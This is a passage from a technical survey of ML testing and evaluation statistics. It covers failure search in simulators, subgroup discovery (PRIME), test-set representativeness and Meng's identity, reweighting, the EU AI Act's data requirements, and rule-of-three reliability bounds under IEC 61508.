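| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| Driving along a track by camera | 12.2 | 6.8 |

The difference for the humanoid robot could be due to chance (p = 0.10). No search algorithm was best on all three tasks, and a team would not know in advance which to choose. On the parking task, DreamTest found 14.5 new failures with one algorithm and 6.6 with another.

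Many of the failures a search finds may already have been recorded during training. When Xu and colleagues paired DreamTest with a genetic algorithm on the driving task, about 37 of the 50 runs failed, but 33 of those were exact copies of failures in the training log. The log can also be out of date, because the agent keeps learning after each failure. When Xu and colleagues re-ran logged failures from the parking task, the finished agent no longer failed on about 60% of them.

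DreamTest was less useful in unfamiliar conditions. It ranked a failing parking set-up above a successful one about 82% of the time on set-ups like those in the log, but only 63% of the time when the agent had never been sent to the target space. Xu and colleagues use the score only to rank set-ups, because they trained the world model on extra copies of failed episodes and the score is therefore not a probability of failure.

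### The gap between simulation and reality

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of ordinary runs in the same simulator, but they may not match results on real roads. They cite a scheme that describes a driving scenario in six layers, and they modelled mainly two, the shape of the road and the objects moving on it. Weather and temporary changes to the road belong to other layers, so the estimated crash rate does not include the effects of fog or closed ramps.

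As with any use of the failure-rate formula, the estimate also depends on how accurately the team knows the frequencies in real traffic. Running more simulated trips would not reveal a mistake in those frequencies.

Simulated objects may not move or look like real ones. The simulated cars in Feng and colleagues' study completed every lane change in one second, faster than most drivers do, so some of the crashes may involve moves that are rare on real roads. A simulator that gives the tested car the exact position of every other vehicle also leaves out camera errors. Tests with simulated camera images can include these errors, but the images can also contain patterns that real ones lack, like the repeated roadside texture that misled the detector described earlier.

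Feng and colleagues narrowed the gap by driving a real car through virtual traffic on two test tracks. They reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. They calculated that testing in normal traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track. However, the simulator still controlled how the other vehicles behaved.

If a simulator produces a failure that could not happen in reality, developers can often discover this by trying to reproduce the failure on a test track. They have no such check for real failures that the simulator cannot produce. The same problem arises when developers test language-model agents with simulated responses from tools such as email or a database.

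### Groups of inputs on which a model does badly

For a classifier, a search can also run over labelled images that the team already has. The aim is to find groups of images on which accuracy is low and to describe each group in words, so that developers know what to fix. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, begin with the words. A separate model tags every image with the objects and attributes it shows, such as "snow", "branch" or "black". PRIME then tries all combinations of up to four tags within each class and reports a combination if it meets three conditions:

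- Enough images have all the tags, for example at least 30.
- The classifier's accuracy on those images is well below its accuracy on the whole class, for example by at least 30 percentage points.
- Removing any one tag gives a group on which the classifier does clearly better.

In one example, a classifier recognised 86% of all apes but only 42% of those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". It recognised 41% of apes in new images with the same three tags. It recognised about 55% of apes with any two of the tags and about 70% with any one, so a search through single tags would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

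In a collection of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, PRIME found 132 groups in less than five minutes. About 86% of the groups still had a drop in accuracy of at least 25 points on new images from the same source. On photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorted by age, about 79% of the groups had a drop of at least 20 points. Rezaei and colleagues had required a drop of 30 points to select the groups in both collections, so the test on new images was somewhat easier to pass. The drop normally shrinks somewhat on new images, because a group is more likely to be selected if its first images happened to be unusually hard.

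The tags limit what PRIME can find. In a check on 100 photographs of butterflies, about 87% of the tags were correct, and the tagging model found about 82% of the tags that applied. Tags can also be ambiguous, since "white" may describe the animal or something behind it. PRIME also discards tags that appear on fewer than 50, 100 or 200 images, depending on the collection. This makes the results more reliable, but it removes the rare conditions that a team may most want to find.

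PRIME needs labelled images, which a team may not have for a new setting. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can work without labels by treating images as easy if the model is confident on them and hard if it is not. The method groups similar images within each set, then looks for sentences that fit a group of hard images but not the most similar group of easy ones. It also works for models that divide a street scene into road, cars and people. Without labels, it will miss mistakes that the model makes confidently, and it can choose only from sentences that people or a language model wrote beforehand.

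### False alarms from testing many groups

With 100 tags, there are about 4.1 million combinations of up to four. Most appear in too few images to be considered, but a search may still check very many groups, and some will look bad by chance.

Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of being right on any image, whatever its group, so that no group is weak. In a group of 30 images, the chance that it gets half or fewer right is about 1 in 4,300. A search through 100,000 such groups would wrongly report about 23 as weaknesses.

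The usual correction is to require stronger evidence of failure in each group. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the team would report a group only if the classifier got at least 19 of its 30 images wrong. But this threshold would miss about 90% of the groups on which the classifier's true accuracy is 50%.

Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, propose checking fewer groups and choosing them more carefully. Their system prompts a language model with a description of the task and the data to suggest groups on which the tested model is likely to fail. For a model that makes predictions about patients, it suggested older patients and those with several illnesses. The system turned each suggestion into a filter, such as "age at least 72", and compared accuracy within the group with overall accuracy. The difference was 19 points for older patients.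 For patients with several illnesses it was three points, which could easily be chance, so the system rejected that suggestion.

Rauba and colleagues measured how many weaknesses automated methods miss by making a model worse on one, two or three of five subgroups in simulated data. Their system missed none of the weaknesses when there was one, 5% when there were two and 38% when there were three. The best method that used only the data missed 5%, 40% and 68%. The subgroups came from features such as age, race and income, which a language model would probably suggest first, so the result is less informative about weaknesses that nobody would expect, such as trouble with yellow clothing.

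The system works only on data in tables with meaningful column names. It could not have found the skin classifier's reliance on surgical ink unless someone had recorded which photographs contained ink.

A team with enough data can also search one half of it and check the results on the other half, much as Rezaei and colleagues checked theirs on new images. On the second half, the team needs to test only the 132 groups that the search reported, not every combination it tried. Even if all 132 were false alarms, only about seven would pass a test with a 5% threshold. However, each half contains only half as many examples of every rare group.

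### Generated test inputs

If a team has too few inputs of some kind, it can generate more. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches for images. One makes small changes to existing images, on the assumption that the right label stays the same. The other uses a generative model, a neural network that produces new images resembling those it learned from. The new images can differ more from the existing ones, but nobody has confirmed what each one shows.

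In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) use a generative model that turns a list of numbers and a class, such as the digit 4, into an image. To find a failure, they gradually mix in the numbers for a rival class, such as 9, and look for the smallest mixture that changes the classifier's answer. The classifier has made a mistake if the image still looks like a 4, but if it now looks like a 9, the classifier is right and the test is invalid.

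Software first discards images that have changed too much. Human judges then decide whether the rest still show the intended class, and they reject many of them. Merabishvili and colleagues could raise the share of valid images by moving the numbers closer to their average, which makes the images more typical.

| Images | Valid without the adjustment | Valid with the best adjustment |
|---|---|---|
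| Handwritten digits | 44% | 80% |
| Clothing | 92% | 100% |
| Small colour photographs | 52% | 68% |

Each figure comes from 25 images, so the 44% has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the gain for colour photographs could be due to chance. For digits, the adjustment that gave 80% also made the images less varied. A team that adjusts its images this way gets more usable tests, but fewer of them will show unusual handwriting.

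Human judges are needed because the method looks for images near the boundary between two classes, where people may also be unsure. The classifier cannot decide the correct label because it is the system being tested. A second classifier could help, but it might make the same mistakes. With automation, people therefore judge images instead of making them. For digits, the method without the adjustment produced 11 valid failures from 504 starting points.

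Generative models also have limits. Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt one of their four tools to the larger, more varied photographs in ImageNet. Newer generators produce much more realistic images, but these can still show the wrong thing. Generators also can't be relied on for conditions missing from their training data, so generating the X-rays described earlier required real images from the new scanner.

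Generated data can also help to estimate accuracy in small groups. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues give an example from census data in which the test set included only two records for one group of older Black people. They train a generative model on the whole test set, then use it to produce many more records for the small group. In their experiments, this gave more accurate estimates than the real records alone, because the generator could apply patterns it had learned from larger groups. However, the generated records add no new information about the small group. If the pattern there is different, two real records are unlikely to reveal it. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and report how much their estimates differ, but all the generators learn about the small group from the same two records.

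### What a discovered failure is worth

Of these methods, only importance sampling gives a failure rate. On the parking task, 29% of the runs that DreamTest proposed were new failures, compared with about 1% of randomly chosen runs, so the first figure can't be used as the failure rate. PRIME's groups can't be used directly in the failure-rate formula because they overlap. A photograph of a black ape hanging from a branch may belong to several groups, and adding up the groups would count it several times.

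A developer could reply that a failure is worth finding however rare it is, because it shows a real weakness that someone can fix. Lee and colleagues reported the near-collisions they found to the ACAS X developers, who could study each one without knowing exactly how often it would occur. Even a rare failure can also happen many times across a large fleet.

The reply is convincing when the failure could happen in real use and developers can do something about it. It does not apply to a crash that no driver could avoid, or to a digit that people can't read either. If a search finds 200 failures and developers only have time to fix 20, they also need at least a rough idea of how often each one occurs and how much harm it does.

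A failure described in words is more useful than a single failed input for estimating how often similar inputs occur in real use. With PRIME's tags, a team could run the tagging model on 10,000 unlabelled images from real use and count how many show a black ape hanging from a branch. This would roughly estimate how common such images are without hand labelling, although tagging errors would affect the count.

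## Judging whether the test cases represent real use

The mix of cases in a test set can change a model's score as much as a real improvement would, whether a person or a search program picked the cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, describes a classifier that tells cats from dogs, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The developer has promised a customer in Germany that it will be right 90% of the time, and the customer hires two experienced testers, who each choose 1,000 photographs.

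| Test set | Cats | Dogs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cats | 900 | 100 | 94% |
| Mostly dogs | 100 | 900 | 86% |
| Typical random draw in Germany | 571 | 429 | 90.7% |

The last row uses Wiesbrock's figure of about four cats for every three dogs in Germany. One tester would advise the customer to accept the classifier and the other would advise against it, although neither made a labelling or arithmetic mistake.

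The right mix also depends on the product. Dogs would probably make up a larger share of the animals filmed by a street-corner camera than of all pets, because many cats stay indoors. The classifier's accuracy there would then be lower than 90.7%.

### Four meanings of "representative"

Both testers could honestly call their photographs representative, because the word has several meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reduce them to three measurable ones: the sample has the same proportions as the population, includes all the relevant groups, or consists of typical cases. Statisticians also call a randomly drawn sample representative, which describes how it was chosen rather than what it contains.

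| Meaning | Cats and dogs | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions | 571 cats and 429 dogs | An overall rate, but only if the chosen cats and dogs are like those in real use |
| All groups present | 500 cats and 500 dogs, with every breed included | A separate score for each group, under the same condition |
| Typical cases | One ordinary cat and one ordinary dog | An illustration, but no rate |
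| Random draw | Photographs drawn by lot from all those the system will receive | An overall rate with a known margin of error |

Statisticians took about 40 years to settle on random sampling. According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021), the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed in 1895 that a sample could replace a full count if it was an "approximate miniature" of the population. Others later tried choosing cases that matched the population's average on some known feature. To learn the average length of people's right arms, for example, they could measure people whose left arms were of average length. This works for arms because the two lengths are closely related, but the method ran into problems in practice because relationships are usually weaker.

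In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of selection instead of the sample. Under the theory that grew from this work, every member of the population needs a known chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal. A random draw of 1,000 German pet photographs can contain too many dogs by chance, but a statistician can calculate how often that will happen. About 95% of such draws would contain between 398 and 460 dogs. Random selection also tends to balance features that nobody has measured, such as the lighting or the animal's age, which matching only the ratio of cats to dogs does not do.

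Developers of datasets aim for variety more often than for matching the proportions of a population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. Of these, 93 described their data as covering a range of groups or conditions, while 25 compared the data's proportions with those of a population. Another 12 claimed that their data were representative without justifying the claim. One of these described text from Wikipedia as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". Some papers were more careful. One that introduced a dataset of European churches acknowledged that two thirds of it came from Germany, France, the UK and Spain, probably because Wikipedia's contributors are more active there.

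One reason to want coverage in a test set is that a random sample can miss failures affecting smaller groups. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system for detecting hate speech in Portuguese. Brazilians would write most of the posts in a random sample, so the test could miss failures on posts from Angola or Mozambique. Meanings vary by country, and the same word can mean a queue in Portugal and be a slur in Brazil.

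A team can test enough rare cases and still estimate the overall failure rate if it controls how likely each case is to be selected. Suppose 1% of posts come from Mozambique. The team draws 500 posts at random from Mozambique and 500 from everywhere else, and finds failure rates of 20% and 5%. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 5%, or about 5.2%. This method requires a complete collection of posts to draw from, which teams that build test sets by hand seldom have.

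### Meng's identity

A formula shows how far a sample's average can be from the truth when nobody controlled the selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived it for surveys, but it applies equally to test sets:

measured accuracy − real accuracy = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the target population that is in the test set. The standard deviation σ measures how much results vary from case to case, and equals √(p × (1 − p)) if the real accuracy is p. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a case being in the test set and the model getting it right. It is positive if easy cases are more likely to enter the test set and negative if hard cases are.

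The formula follows from the definitions. The error equals the covariance between selection and correctness, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which here are √(f × (1 − f)) for selection and σ for correctness. Dividing by f gives the formula. It holds for any sample as long as the recorded results are right, so it doesn't account for label errors.

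Suppose a product will receive 1 billion images and its developers test it on 1 million of them, so that f = 0.001. Its real accuracy is 90%, which makes σ 0.3, and ρ is 0.005. Then

error = 0.005 × √999 × 0.3 ≈ 0.047

The test gives an accuracy of 94.7% instead of 90%. If the developers used the standard formula for random samples, they would report a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. The number of random images that would typically give an error this large is

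equivalent random sample = f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ ρ² = 0.001 ÷ 0.999 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 40

The million images are therefore about as informative as 40 random ones. Meng warns that the larger a sample like this is, the more confident we become in a wrong estimate.

The value of 0.005 comes from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential race, from which Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that plan to the survey. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random.

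A correlation of 0.005 sounds negligible, but in the image example it means that the images the model gets right are twice as likely to be in the test set as those it gets wrong. Meng notes something similar about the election, where a gap of 0.1 percentage points in response rates was large compared with an overall response rate of 1%. For test sets it is often easier to think in terms of this ratio. If images that the model gets right are r times as likely to enter the test set, then on average

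measured accuracy = r × p ÷ (r × p + 1 − p)

With r = 2 and p = 0.9, this again gives 94.7%. The population size no longer appears in the formula, so the same bias would produce the same average error with 10,000 images out of a trillion. When failures are rare, the measured failure rate is roughly the real one divided by r, so a team whose selection method makes failures half as likely to appear will measure about half the real failure rate.

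### Goldman and Tsotsos's case against held-out test sets

Goldman and Tsotsos use Meng's identity to argue that a held-out set of test images can show that a model's failure rate is below a required limit only if the images are a random sample of real use. Their premises are that image datasets are quota samples, that nobody can calculate the identity's correlation term, ρ, from the test set itself, and that more data will not remove the bias.

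In a quota sample, someone fixes the number of cases in each group but fills the groups by convenience. Developers of image datasets typically list some classes, decide how many images each should have, and get the images from search engines or photographers. A quota sample gives reliable estimates only if the features that define the groups account for each case's chance of selection and the choice within each group is close to random. The group sizes must also come from a reliable source, and cases that could never have entered the sample must resemble those that did. Neyman showed that a sample of Italian towns chosen to match the country on some features was unsatisfactory for others.

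Quota sampling describes GeoDE, the collection of household objects, very well. It describes ObjectNet less accurately, because ObjectNet's developers randomly assigned rooms and camera angles, although they did not randomly choose the homes or the objects. It also describes motion-triggered wildlife cameras poorly, because nobody fills quotas of animals, although people still decide where to put the cameras. Although few image datasets are quota samples in every respect, the rest of the argument depends only on the fact that few are random samples of real use.

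A team cannot calculate the correlation ρ from the test set alone, because every image in the set was selected and there are no unselected images to compare them with. If it could, it would also be able to calculate the exact error of its estimate without knowing anything about the other images, which is impossible.

Other data can reveal the correlation, however. Meng could estimate it because the election results were public. A team could label a random sample of images from one place where its model is already used and compare the accuracy there with the test score. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this method, but want convincing evidence before anyone applies the result to a different setting. Meng is more hopeful, and suggests using values from similar studies to work out a plausible range. If earlier comparisons gave values of r between 0.5 and 2, a measured failure rate of 1% would suggest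 a real one between about 0.5% and 2%. That range is wide, but it may be narrow enough for a product that can tolerate a 5% failure rate.

Collecting more images in the same way leaves the bias unchanged. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. They calculate that a team would have to test half of all possible images to be confident of an estimate within five percentage points, which means 5 × 10¹⁹ images for a population of 10²⁰.

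The last calculation is weaker evidence than it seems because it assumes a correlation of 0.1, which is possible when a team tests half the population but not when it tests a tiny part of it. With 1 billion images out of 10²⁰ and a real accuracy of 50%, the correlation can't be larger than about 0.000003, even if the model gets every selected image right. If images that the model gets right are 10% more likely to enter the test set, the measured accuracy is about 2.4 points too high, however large the population is. A modest test set can therefore be accurate to within five points if the selection is only mildly biased, but it is hard to show that the bias is mild.

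Goldman and Tsotsos also derive an upper bound on the error, which can be as high as 50 percentage points and does not shrink as the test set grows. An error that large would occur if the real accuracy were 50% and the team chose only images the model gets right. Meng describes similar bounds on the correlation in election surveys as "far looser than likely in practice". In a survey of 1% of an evenly split electorate, the correlation could in theory reach 0.1, about 20 times the estimate for Trump voters. The upper bound shows that a team can't guarantee the accuracy of its estimate without knowing something about how it selected the images, though it doesn't show that most estimates are badly wrong.

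Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to cases where someone must demonstrate a failure rate below a threshold, which is where it is strongest. They cite a limit for road vehicles of one failure per 100 million hours of driving. A hand-picked test set can't establish a rate that low, and even a random sample would have to be enormous. Their statement that held-out test sets have no theoretical basis is too broad, though, because a random part of a collection does give a sound estimate of accuracy on the rest. But that estimate gives no reason to think that the collection resembles real use.

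### Ranking models on a biased test set

Choosing the better of two models requires less than certifying one. If a test set is too easy for both models, the two errors may largely cancel out in the comparison. But the wrong mix can still reverse the ranking. Suppose a rival classifier recognises 97% of cats and 80% of dogs:

| Test set | Original classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cats | 94% | 95.3% |
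| Mostly dogs | 86% | 81.7% |
| Typical random draw in Germany | 90.7% | 89.7% |

The rival scores higher on the mostly-cats test set but would do worse in Germany. A classifier that recognised 96% of cats and 86% of dogs would beat the original on any mix of cats and dogs. A team can therefore trust a ranking more if the same model does best in every group, provided the groups include everything that matters.

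Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that developers study how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy. This can reveal problems that no score would, such as a ship detector that uses the water around the ship to identify it. But developers often study a model's reasoning by looking at particular images, which they also have to choose.

### Random samples of real use

Some settings allow a random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of those the model will receive there.

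Experts don't need to label all of them. Suppose the hospital takes 100,000 X-rays a year and experts label 2,000 picked at random by a computer. If the model fails on 5% of those 2,000, the margin of error is about one percentage point. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the soup is well stirred, however big the pot is.

A result from one hospital's test set applies only to that hospital. Applying it to a neighbouring hospital assumes that the patients and scanners there are similar, and each further hospital adds another assumption. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote a proposal for every healthcare provider to build its own local test set, which would avoid those assumptions but require each provider to label its own data. Logs of real conversations can serve a similar purpose for language models.

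A team may have both a large convenient test set and a small random one. Meng's analysis implies that the team should give the small one far more weight than its size suggests. In the earlier example, 400 random images would give a better estimate of accuracy than the million convenient ones, because the million give an estimate only about as good as 40 random images would. The million would still be more useful for finding rare failures.

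### The further difficulty for out-of-distribution test sets

A held-out test set is at least a sample of something real, such as one hospital's records, but developers of an OOD test set deliberately make it different from the data they know. They often look for hard cases, which would make ρ negative and the score too low. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that accuracy on a non-random test set overestimates real accuracy. This need not be true of a set like ObjectNet, which includes images of chairs lying upside down in bathrooms.

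The more basic problem is that nobody knows how often each shift will occur. Suppose a model for reading X-rays fails on 3% of images from familiar scanners and 15% of images from a new one. Its failure rate after release depends on how many hospitals buy the new scanner:

| Share of images from the new scanner | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 9.0% |

The 3% and the 15% come from the test, but the first column is a forecast of sales. A team can publish the whole table instead of a single number, so each hospital can find the row closest to its situation.

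The test may also include too few examples of the shift itself. Ten thousand images from one new hospital give a precise failure rate for that hospital, but it is only one example of a new hospital. Suppose a team tests its model in five randomly chosen hospitals and accuracy falls by 2, 5, 8, 12 and 23 percentage points. The average drop is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so the average drop across all hospitals could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points. More images from the same five hospitals would hardly narrow that range. The team would need to test in more hospitals and get each one's agreement to share patient data.

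When nobody knows how often each condition occurs in real use, developers can set a limit on the failure rate in each condition separately. If the model fails on no more than 3% of images from each scanner, it will fail on no more than 3% of any mixture of them. Separate limits also protect small groups. Wiesbrock describes a system for detecting people on railway tracks that is allowed to miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system would roughly meet the requirement while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore wants the limit to apply to each group. However, every group then needs enough test cases of its own, and conditions that nobody listed remain untested.

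### Reweighting the results

If a test set has the wrong proportions, a team can correct the results afterwards by giving each case a weight:

weight = group's share of real use ÷ group's share of the test set

In the mostly-cats test set, dogs make up 10% of the photographs but 42.9% of real use, so each dog gets a weight of 4.29 and each cat a weight of 0.63. The weighted accuracy is 0.571 × 95% + 0.429 × 85%, or 90.7%, and the mostly-dogs test set gives the same result. This calculation is the failure-rate formula with the two animals as the conditions.

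Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The mostly-cats test set contains only 100 dogs, which account for 43% of the result after reweighting. Its margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 random photographs, so its 1,000 photographs give an estimate about as precise as 335 random ones would.

The method also depends on assumptions that the test set can't confirm. Goldman and Tsotsos list several, which in this example would mean the following:

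- The team knows the real shares of cats and dogs from a reliable source, such as a census or a good random sample.
- Every kind of photograph in real use had some chance of entering the test set. If the testers used only images from the internet, photographs that nobody posts had no chance.
- The information used for weighting accounts for every difference in the chances of selection. If only the species counts, the dogs in the test set must be like the dogs in real use.

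The last assumption is the hardest to defend. Suppose 30% of real dog photographs are taken in the dark, the classifier recognises only 60% of those, and the testers chose only well-lit pictures. The classifier would recognise 77.5% of dogs in real use, and its overall accuracy would be 87.5%, below the promised 90%. Weighting the test results by species would still give an estimated overall accuracy of 90.7%. If the testers had included some dark pictures and labelled them as such, they could have weighted by lighting too, but each feature they add multiplies the number of groups.

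A team using importance sampling also weights its results, but it knows each case's chance of selection exactly because it sets those chances in the simulator. With hand-picked cases, the team has to estimate them. Meng warns that small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the result, because a case with a very low estimated chance of selection gets a very large weight. If the team estimates a chance of 1 in 10,000 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000, that case counts ten times too much.

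### A probabilistic model of the operational design domain

Weighting a driverless train's test results would require knowing how often every combination of track, weather, signals and people occurs. Wiesbrock proposes modelling these frequencies before testing begins. The model starts with an ontology, a structured description of what can occur in the operational design domain, including the properties of these things and how they are related. For a railway, this includes how sharply the track curves and how far away each signal is. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, and the model gives each class a probability.

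In the pet example, 3/7 of the animals are dogs. If a third of dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, so about 143 of 1,000 test photographs should show a black dog.

Larger domains have far too many classes for anyone to enter the probabilities by hand. The earlier example of 12 factors with four values each has almost 17 million combinations. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller enters the probability of each value separately, which takes only 48 numbers, and adds simple rules about which factors depend on each other, such as that fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

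A team can use such a model in several ways:

- It can draw test cases at random from the model and then find, stage or simulate them.
- It can reweight existing results, if it can assign every old test case to a class and has tests for every class that occurs with more than negligible probability.
- It can agree on the model with the customer in advance, so that both know what "90% accuracy" refers to.

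Selecting test cases with a statistical model improves on covering arrays, in which a common combination and a very rare one may each appear once. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments on a simple example, even rough statistical models gave much better results than combinatorial selection.

The calculated probabilities are only as accurate as the rules, though. Suppose there is fog in 2% of scenes and a person on the track in one scene out of 10,000. If the two are independent, they occur together in two scenes out of a million. If people are three times as likely to be on the track in fog, they occur together in six. A modeller with no data on people in fog has to guess which figure is closer, and the guess changes the weight given to what may be the most dangerous scenes.

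Wiesbrock advises modellers to keep dividing classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, but admits that this can hardly be done systematically. It would require knowing what makes the system fail, which is partly what the test is meant to find.

Meng's analysis shows that weighting can increase the error as well as reduce it, so Wiesbrock's claim that "any approximation of the underlying population is better than none" isn't always true. A test set of 500 cats and 500 dogs gives an unweighted accuracy of 90%, close to the real 90.7%. If the team wrongly believes that 90% of the photographs will show dogs, weighting lowers the result to 86%. It would be safer to calculate the result under several plausible models of the domain and report how much it varies.

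### What regulators require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting of that use.

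These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include Article 10.

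The Act doesn't define "sufficiently representative". Its mention of statistical properties suggests that a test set should match the proportions of groups in real use, while its mention of completeness and particular groups suggests that the set should cover all the relevant groups. A developer of hiring software could defend a test set with the same mix of people as last year's applicants, or one with equal numbers from every group. The two could give different failure rates, and neither would necessarily be a random sample. The postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to explain how developers can comply. According to Data Protection Report, once the EU has published a standard, regulators will presume that a developer who follows it meets the corresponding duties.

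Aviation engineers face the same problem under much stricter limits on failure. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a target of no more than one failure per billion flight hours for each key component of an aircraft. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, list data quality and representativeness among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning. Their working group included engineers from Airbus, Thales and Safran, and from railway and car companies. An inspector can check ordinary software line by line against its written requirements, but has no comparable way to check that a million images contain what the aircraft will encounter.

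Whether a developer can prove that its data are representative depends on which meaning of "representative" the regulator adopts. Coverage is the easiest to prove, because an inspector can compare the test set with an agreed list of groups and conditions. An inspector can check matching proportions only for features recorded in both the test set and real use. An inspector can't confirm random selection from the finished test set, but can examine how the developer drew it, including which records were available, what chance each had of being selected, and how many were missing or unusable. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who argued that a match on the features someone has checked justifies assuming a match on those no one can check only if the selection was random. A developer with a new product has no records of real use, so its claim about proportions has to rely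 on a forecast of who will use the product and where.

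## Calculating what a test without failures proves

Even a team that can draw test cases at random from the target population may miss a rare failure, because a test of practical size may not include any case that triggers it. The team can use simple arithmetic to work out how many cases it has to test without a failure before it can claim that the failure rate is below a given level.

### The rule of three

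If a system fails on a share p of real cases, the chance that n independent random cases include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that has seen n clean cases wants to know how large p could be before such a result would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if its chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

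95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, and supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 clean cases. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, as in the earlier calculation for missing scenario types.

At one minute per answer, a person would need 500 hours to check 30,000 cases. If 3% of the labels were wrong, they would add about 900 apparent failures for someone to recheck.

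The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, at most 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular system fails less often than 1 in 10,000, which also depends on what the team knew before the test.

A system needs to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing:

| True failure rate | Chance of 30,000 clean cases |
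|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 90% |

A single failure raises the bound from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the team would need about 47,000 cases in total to make the same claim. Most developers would rather repair the system than keep testing it. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a repaired program as a new one because the repair may have added a fault, so the count of test cases restarts from zero. The same applies to a neural network after retraining, as with stress tests.

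Passing a test also proves less if the team has made repeated attempts. Suppose a team retrains after every failed test and draws 30,000 new cases each time, but every version still fails on one case in 10,000. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. After 14 versions, the chance that one has passed is about 51%.

### The failure rates that safety standards allow

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. It sets one scale for systems that act only on demand, such as a reactor shutdown system, and another for systems that work continuously. The table applies the rule of three to both scales.

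| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

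Engineers can feasibly test a system that acts only on demand. Littlewood reports that they tested the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England on about 46,000 demands, the number needed for 99% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They ran this test after the station had its licence. The licensing experts had only earlier tests, which were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands. After weighing those tests with other evidence, the experts accepted a claim of 1 in 1,000 instead of the 1 in 10,000 originally required.

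Systems that run continuously are much harder to test. Showing that a system meets the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

Standards therefore rely largely on prescribed development practices, which become stricter at each higher level. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted these practices as a way to build good systems but not as proof of a failure rate. They found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) showed about a system's reliability.

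### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

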